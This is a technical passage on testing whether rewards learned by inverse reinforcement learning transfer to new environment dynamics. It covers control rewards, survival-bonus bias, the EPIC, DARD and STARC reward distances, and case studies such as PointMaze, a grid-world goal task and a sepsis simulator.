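| High | A wrong reward has the same best policy here | Test other dynamics, and compare the two rewards directly |
| High | The agent only had to survive, or to end the episode | Train on a constant reward |
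| High | Anyone could have guessed the task | Train on a hand-written reward |
| High | The old behaviour still works | Policy transfer |
| High | Training stopped before the policy found a flaw in the reward | Train for longer |
| High | The oracle is weak | Train the oracle with a better algorithm |
| Low | The reward depends on the source dynamics | Retraining works in the source but fails in the target |
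| Low | The reward can't train any new policy | Retraining fails in the source too |
| Low | The algorithm failed to optimize a good reward | The oracle's policy earns more learned return than the new policy |
| Low | The target is too hard | The oracle fails as well |
| Low | The learned reward has no way to express part of the true one, such as a control cost | Break the return into its terms |

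Teams that followed the earlier steps already have results for most of these checks. They mainly still need to test the control rewards and compare the learned reward directly with the true one.

### Control rewards

A *control reward* is a reward that the experimenters make themselves, so they know its faults. They train policies on it with the same scaling, algorithm, budget and target environments that they use for the learned reward.

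| Control reward | How to make it | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with correct shaping | Add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), using the state the agent actually reaches | The test works as intended, since this reward is right |
| True reward with absorbed shaping | Add the same term, using the state the action would have led to in the source | The target can't detect this dependence on the source dynamics |
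| Constant | Give +1 per step, or −1 if the learned reward is mostly negative | Survival, or a quick end, is enough for a good score |
| Hand-written guess | Reward forward speed, or penalize distance to the goal | The test can be passed without demonstrations |
| Shuffled learned reward | Reassign the learned values to other states | The sign and spread of the values matter more than where they are |

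The reward with absorbed shaping is the most important of these controls, and it also helps in choosing the targets. A learned state-action reward gets its shaping through a network, so it is worth making a second version of the control the same way, by labeling source transitions with the correctly shaped reward and training a network of the same size as the learned reward's on those labels. A state-only network can't store a term that differs between actions, so for state-only methods experimenters should compute the control with a copy of the source simulator.

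A hand-written guess at the reward can be a strong baseline. McKinney and colleagues point out that the true reward of the Half Cheetah is essentially linear in the observation, the action and the next observation, so a one-line reward for forward speed gets most of it right. A learned reward that only matches this guess may still be correct, but the demonstrations weren't needed to get that score.

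Shuffling is easy with a finite list of states. For a robot, experimenters can standardize the reward network's inputs and put them in a random order, so that a knee angle, for example, goes in where a torso speed should. They need to keep the same order throughout training and rescale the network's output to its original mean and spread. They also need to try several orders, because any one of them may reward useful behaviour by luck.

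### Survival bonuses

Experimenters should test a constant reward even if nobody suspects a survival bonus. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trained a policy on the output of an untrained GAIL discriminator, which gave 0.5 for every state and action. With the common reward formula −log(1 − D), this amounts to a constant reward of about 0.69 per step, which contains no information about the task. On the Hopper, the policy still reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the demonstrator's, and did better than behavioral cloning.

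A trained discriminator can have the same problem. In an example from the paper, the demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. Another policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. Suppose the discriminator distinguishes these two behaviours as well as possible.

| Step | Share of demonstrator's steps | Share of looping policy's steps | D | Reward |
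|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

With a discount of 0.99, the demonstrator's route earns 1.78 and the loop earns 2.44. The discriminator correctly classifies the step back as one the demonstrator never takes, but its lowest possible reward is zero. The detour therefore reduces the return only slightly, through discounting, and the agent collects the reward for going from 1 to 2 twice.

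A reward of log D is never positive, so an agent can reduce its losses by ending the episode early. AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues explain that it still tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily distinguish the policy from the demonstrator, so agents often learn to finish episodes early instead of imitating.

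These biases arise because the methods implicitly assign a reward of zero to all the time after an episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues instead treat the end as a state that lasts forever, mark it with an extra input, and let the discriminator learn its reward. It's easy to see why this removes the bias of an untrained discriminator. If every step, including those after the end, has reward c, an episode of T steps earns

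c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) + γᵀc/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ)

The total doesn't depend on T, so the agent gains nothing by prolonging the episode or ending it early. In tests where a simulated robot arm had to finish a task quickly, the uncorrected −log(1 − D) reward failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method learned quickly.

If a method learns a reward for the end state, the experimenters have to freeze that value with the rest of the learned reward and use it during retraining. Leaving it out would bring the bias back in the target environment, even if the method had avoided it in the source environment.

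### A score of 0.90 against a control at 0.85

In this invented example, a walking robot gets 1 point for every step it stays upright and a smaller amount for moving forward. An episode ends when it falls, or after 1,000 steps. The experimenters change its legs and get these average returns in the target:

| Policy | Upright | Forward | Total | Share of oracle's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward (oracle) | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 | 1.00 |
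| Trained on the learned reward | 990 | 90 | 1,080 | 0.90 |
| Trained on a constant +1 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 | 0.85 |
| Copied from the source | 60 | 12 | 72 | 0.06 |

The constant reward in the third row scores nearly as high as the learned reward, even though its robot hardly moves. The learned reward's 0.90 is therefore not clear evidence of success, although it is close to the oracle's score and far above the copied policy's. If the constant reward's return is the floor, the learned reward gets 60 of a possible 180 points, or 33%. It gets 45% of the oracle's forward points.

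Even the difference between 0.90 and 0.85 may be due to chance. Suppose the 0.90 is the average of five learned rewards that scored 0.97, 0.93, 0.92, 0.86 and 0.82. The 95% interval for that average runs from 0.83 to 0.97, which includes the constant's score of 0.85, and that score is also uncertain.

None of this proves that the learned reward is only a survival bonus. It may contain a good deal of information about walking that this target can't reveal. To find out, the experimenters can let every episode run for 1,000 steps, whether or not the robot falls, and drop the upright points from the score. A constant reward then gives a new policy nothing to learn, so only rewards that encourage forward movement can do well. (Falling still matters if a fallen robot can't move forward.)

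If the constant reward had scored 0.20 in the original target, that result would have ruled out survival as the main explanation for the 0.90. The experimenters would still need the other controls, since a reward for forward speed might also have scored 0.90.

### Measuring the distance to the true reward

In a benchmark, the experimenters know the true reward, so they can compare the learned one with it directly. The simplest method is to evaluate both functions at many states, subtract each function's mean to remove any constant offset, and average the squared differences. This suits state-only rewards in environments where the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant, if both rewards are on the same scale. Otherwise, the error can be large even when the two rewards differ only by harmless shaping.

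The equivalent-policy invariant comparison (EPIC) of Gleave and colleagues avoids this problem. It is a *pseudometric*. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes it as well suited to the task because it can assign a distance of zero to rewards that look different but are equivalent. The calculation has four steps.

1. **Choose what to sample.** The experimenters choose a *coverage distribution*, which determines how often each transition (s, a, s′) counts. They also choose a distribution of states and one of actions.
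2. **Average each reward by state.** For a reward R, let m(s) be its average over randomly drawn actions and next states, and let M be the average of m over all states.
3. **Remove the shaping.** Replace R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM. Any shaping in R also changes the averages, and the two changes cancel.
4. **Compute the correlation.** If ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over the coverage distribution, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for equivalent rewards and at most 1. Correlation ignores positive scaling and added constants.

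In the three-state example, the true reward is +1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B. If the two actions are equally likely, m is 0 for S, 1 for A and −1 for B. M is 0 if A and B are equally likely. After step 3, the true reward becomes +0.9 for entering A, −0.9 for entering B and 0 for entering S. The fully shaped reward, frozen by state and action, averages zero in every state, so it stays +0.9 for action a in S, −0.9 for action b in S and 0 otherwise.

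In the source environment, action a always enters A and b always enters B, so the two adjusted rewards agree on every transition. The next table gives the EPIC distance from the true reward for three choices of coverage. Every listed transition out of S has equal weight, and the transitions out of A and B don't affect the result because both adjusted rewards are zero there.

| Transitions covered | Correct shaping | 40% frozen shaping | Full frozen shaping |
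|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target with a and b swapped | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Source and swapped target together | 0 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

An experimenter who sampled only source transitions would conclude that both wrong rewards were correct. With transitions from only the swapped target, the test detects the error in the fully shaped reward but not in the 40% version, the same result as retraining there. With the combined sample, it detects both errors, because the sample includes each action with each of its possible results.

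Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance limits the regret, which is another name for suboptimality. For finite environments, the regret is at most

16K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward (its root-mean-square value) and K measures how much more often the two optimal policies make a transition than the coverage distribution includes it. The bound applies to new dynamics as well. But if a policy in the target makes a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, there is no finite K and so no guarantee.

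### The PointMaze results

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in the maze that Fu and colleagues used. They learned four rewards: one by regression on true reward values, one from preferences between short pieces of behaviour, and two with AIRL. They also designed a deceptive reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They trained new policies on each reward with PPO, using nine seeds.

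The distances in the table are multiplied by 1,000. They come from three kinds of behaviour in the unchanged maze: random actions, a good policy, and a mixture that switches between the two with probability 0.05 at each step.

| Reward | Random | Good policy | Mixture | Return, unchanged maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
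| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, those with small distances give good returns in both mazes, and the ranking by distance is the same in all three columns. This supports EPIC, but the test is not demanding, because it has only four rewards, two good and two bad. The good ones, learned by regression and from preferences, also had an advantage because their labels came from the true reward, while AIRL learned only from demonstrations.

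The Mirage reward shows how much the comparison depends on coverage. On data from random behaviour, Mirage looks closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards do, and on data from the good policy it is indistinguishable from the true reward. But policies trained on it fail in both mazes. Data from a mixture of the two behaviours reveals the error because it includes trajectories that get past the wall and then wander.

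The AIRL rows show that a low score in a changed environment isn't always caused by the change. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards scored −5.43 and −5.05 in the unchanged maze, about as well as the policy trained on the true reward. But new policies trained on the learned rewards failed even in that maze, so the moved wall can't explain the low scores in the last column. Fu and colleagues had got a nearly perfect result with state-only AIRL in their version of this test. Their implementation differed from Gleave and colleagues' in several respects, including the form of the reward. Fu and colleagues used a linear reward, while Gleave and colleagues used a neural network with two hidden layers.

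EPIC also takes little compute. On a simpler task, a quick version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds. Gleave and colleagues estimate that training the policies needed to compare by return would have taken over four hours with three seeds.

### DARD and STARC

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that the averages in EPIC's second step pair states at random, so the learned reward has to evaluate impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. The network was not trained on anything like these transitions, so its output for them is likely to be arbitrary. These errors can make a good learned reward look bad.

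Wulfe and colleagues' dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD) draws next states from a model of the environment, so the transitions it uses are possible, or nearly so. Potential-based shaping still doesn't change the distance. In a multi-agent navigation task and a robot-arm task, DARD predicted the performance of policies trained on learned rewards significantly better than the baselines.

"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" recommends DARD for environments whose dynamics are unlikely to change much between learning and deployment, so it is not well suited to transfer tests. In the three-state example, DARD gives the fully shaped reward a distance of 0 when it uses transitions and a model from the source, but a distance of 1 when it uses those from the swapped target. A transfer test that uses DARD therefore needs a model of each target.

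*STARC* (2023) makes a different objection, that EPIC and similar distances are not *sound*. A distance is sound if a small value guarantees a small regret relative to the range of returns possible in the environment. EPIC can violate this because it doesn't remove S′-redistribution, which changes a reward without changing its average over next states.

Suppose the next state is X or Y with equal probability, whatever the agent does. One reward gives +1 for action a and −1 for action b, and another gives the opposite. If both rewards also give +10 for arriving in X and −10 for arriving in Y, the best policy for one is still the worst for the other, because the agent can't influence where it arrives. But the added numbers dominate the correlation between the rewards, which rises to 0.98, so the EPIC distance is only 0.10. The regret bound of Gleave and colleagues still holds, because the added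 numbers also increase ‖R‖.

STARC distances remove shaping and redistribution under stated dynamics, then put the rewards on the same scale before comparing them. These steps match Skalse and Abate's theorem that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. In this example, STARC would give the largest possible distance. However, redistribution depends on the transition probabilities, so two rewards with a STARC distance of zero in the source can be far apart in the target. A claim about five target environments therefore needs a separate distance for each, computed under that environment's dynamics.

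| Distance | What it ignores | Main risk in a transfer test |
|---|---|---|
| Error up to a constant | Added constants | Counts correct shaping as an error |
| EPIC | Shaping, positive scale, constants | Evaluates impossible transitions, and can be small for opposite rewards |
| DARD | Shaping, positive scale, constants | Misses errors if the model describes the source |
| STARC | Shaping, positive scale, constants, redistribution | A result for one environment may not hold in another |

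### Errors where no policy goes

A team whose learned reward yields a high return despite a large reward distance may be right to say that the reward is wrong only in places where no policy goes. A large distance doesn't imply a large regret, and Gleave and colleagues argue that no reward distance could make that implication hold in every environment. For example, the 40% shaped reward has a distance of 0.29 over the combined sample, yet it leads to the best policy in the swapped target.

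A defence of a learned reward has to cover every policy that matters, including the poor ones early in training. Gleave and colleagues suggest that their AIRL rewards were reasonable on transitions from the policy trained alongside them but not on those from a policy starting from scratch. If the team claims to have recovered the reward, the defence also has to cover the policies that would be best under other dynamics.

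Computing the distance on two samples can help tell a recovered reward from one that works by chance. The narrow sample should contain transitions from the new policy and the oracle in the target, saved at all stages of training. The broad sample should cover all plausible transitions under the dynamics the team makes claims about. If the distance is small on the narrow sample and large on the broad one, the reward is probably adequate for this target but not recovered. The team can then use the transitions with the largest errors to look for a new target that would expose those errors.

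### A reward that got lucky

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found a clear case of a wrong reward that kept working after a change. Their agent moves through a small grid, which it sees as an 11 × 11 greyscale image, and gets a reward of 1 when it covers a goal block. In each episode, the goal is at either the top left or the bottom right. They trained a network on transitions from a good policy to predict the true reward from images of the current and next states.

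The network predicted accurately using the wrong rule. Michaud and colleagues measured how much its output changed with each pixel and found that it depended mostly on the second image. Applying the true rule requires the first image, which shows where the goal was before the agent covered it. They suspected that the output depended only on whether a goal was visible, and tested this with handmade images.

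| Handmade transition | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent reaches one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, agent reaches one | 1 | Negative |

The next environment had goals in both corners. The network's outputs there were about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, which was very different from the true rewards. Policies trained on these outputs nevertheless earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. Reaching a goal still hid one of the two blocks, so it was still the best thing to do.

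Michaud and colleagues describe how this reward would fail if the environment gained an object that removes all the goals when the agent touches it. An agent following the learned reward would go straight to the object and get a true return of 0. They did not run this experiment. They also learned their rewards by regression on the true reward, which should be easier than IRL, and the second goal changes the task's layout more than its dynamics. The case therefore shows that a reward learned with a neural network can transfer by chance, but not how often this happens in IRL.

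Results for the Atari game Seaquest show that comparing returns as a ratio can mislead. The network had learned to rely on the score display more than any other feature, and its output became much noisier when the display was removed. A policy trained on the learned reward earned 712 with the display and 540 without it. But training on the true reward also gave a lower return without the display, 934 instead of 1,746, so the ratio of the learned reward's return to the true reward's rose from 41% to 58%.

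Handmade transitions are a useful addition to any transfer test because they don't require training a policy. For a walking robot, experimenters could place the torso at a fixed height and speed, vary only the leg positions, and check whether the learned reward changes much. If it does, the reward probably depends on the demonstrator's gait.

### Equal regret, unequal recovery

Hao and colleagues measured both target performance and reward error in a sepsis treatment simulator with 128 states and 8 actions. The target environment differs from the source in how patients respond to treatment, the discount, and the weight on randomness in the policy. The setting with the least expert data had 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, each with 20 steps. They averaged the results over 10 datasets, with 10 training seeds for each.

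The comparison covers three methods. *Modular* learns the reward first and then solves the target problem with it. *Coupled* estimates the reward and the target's value function together. *Coupled-Offset* starts from the Modular solution and learns a joint correction. The table gives the results for the lowest weight on randomness. Reward error is the average squared error over the source data, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

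| Method | Target regret | Reward error |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 0.171 | 5.63 ± 2.21 |
| Coupled-Offset | 0.168 | 18.62 ± 7.54 |
| Coupled | 0.168 | 4.76 ± 1.89 |

Ranking the methods' rewards by regret alone gives the wrong order. Coupled-Offset matches Coupled on regret but has almost four times the reward error. Its regret is slightly lower than Modular's, but its reward error is more than three times as large.

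Hao and colleagues attribute the large error to how they fix the undetermined part of the reward. They set the reward for no treatment in advance and measure every other action against it, so a mistake about no treatment affects all the rewards in that state. The squared error in the source values for no treatment was 489.2 for Coupled-Offset and 121.8 for Coupled.

The two coupled methods get their policies from a value function that they estimate together with the reward, whereas a standard transfer test would train a new policy on the frozen reward. A new policy trained on Coupled-Offset's reward might do much worse. The result therefore shows that a method can perform well in the target without recovering the reward, but not that its reward would pass a standard transfer test. The regrets are also so close that they hardly distinguish the methods.

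### What one maze and one ant can establish

The state-action version of AIRL serves as an unintended control in the standard maze and ant tests. It failed in both, so both tests can detect at least one kind of wrong reward. The state-only version's success in the maze is therefore good evidence that its reward doesn't just encode the demonstrator's choices.

The maze test can't rule out a reward with a smaller amount of frozen shaping, and the published version has no hand-written reward as a control. If a penalty for distance to the goal does as well as the learned reward, reaching the goal is little evidence of what the method learned from the demonstrations. On the ant, a reward for forward speed would show whether 130.3 points is a good score for a state-only reward. A constant reward would show how many of those points come from staying upright, if that version of the ant gives points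 for that.

Adding more targets helps most when they contradict each other, in the sense that an error that is harmless in one is harmful in another. The three-state example makes it possible to calculate the benefit. Let c be the share of frozen shaping in the learned reward, and let both actions slip to the wrong state with probability p. The agent then prefers action a whenever

1 − 2p + 2pc > 0

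| Target | Right action | The reward fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Actions swapped (p = 1) | b | c is above 0.50 |
| Both slip 60% of the time | b | c is above 0.17 |
| Both slip 40% of the time | a | c is below −0.25 |

A negative share means shaping in the wrong direction. With c = −1, for example, the reward is −0.9 for action a, +0.9 for b, +2 for returning from A and −2 for returning from B. This reward fits the source demonstrations perfectly and passes in both targets where b is the right action. It fails only in the target with 40% slips.

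A good set of targets includes at least one changed environment in which the old behaviour is still correct. Such a target fails the first admission check because the copied policy is still the best one there, so it can't show that a reward is better than a copied policy. But it can catch a reward that changes the agent's behaviour when it shouldn't. The unchanged source environment can't reveal this problem because frozen shaping is harmless there.

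A reward that passes at slip rates of both 40% and 60% must have a shaping share between −0.25 and 0.17. Testing at 49% and 51% instead would narrow this range to about ±0.02, but choosing the wrong action would then lower the return by only 0.19 points, compared with 9.47 in the swapped target. In a noisy robot simulation, a loss that small would be impossible to detect with a realistic number of runs.

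For the maze, a contradictory set could include a wall that blocks the old route, a new shortcut that is slightly better than the old route, and a wall that blocks some other route and leaves the old one best. The controls require no reward learning, though one involves training a small network. Testing five control rewards in three targets and the unchanged source, with two seeds each, takes 40 training runs. At a million steps per run, this adds about 5% to the example budget of 775 million steps for comparing four methods.

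If the learned reward passes under all the tested dynamics and each faulty control fails under at least one of them, the experimenters can rule out the faults they built into the controls, at roughly the strength tested. They can't rule out a fault nobody thought of, such as a network that rewards the disappearance of a goal block. The worst-case score of Villin and colleagues is then the most informative single number to report, along with the list of dynamics and each control's score.
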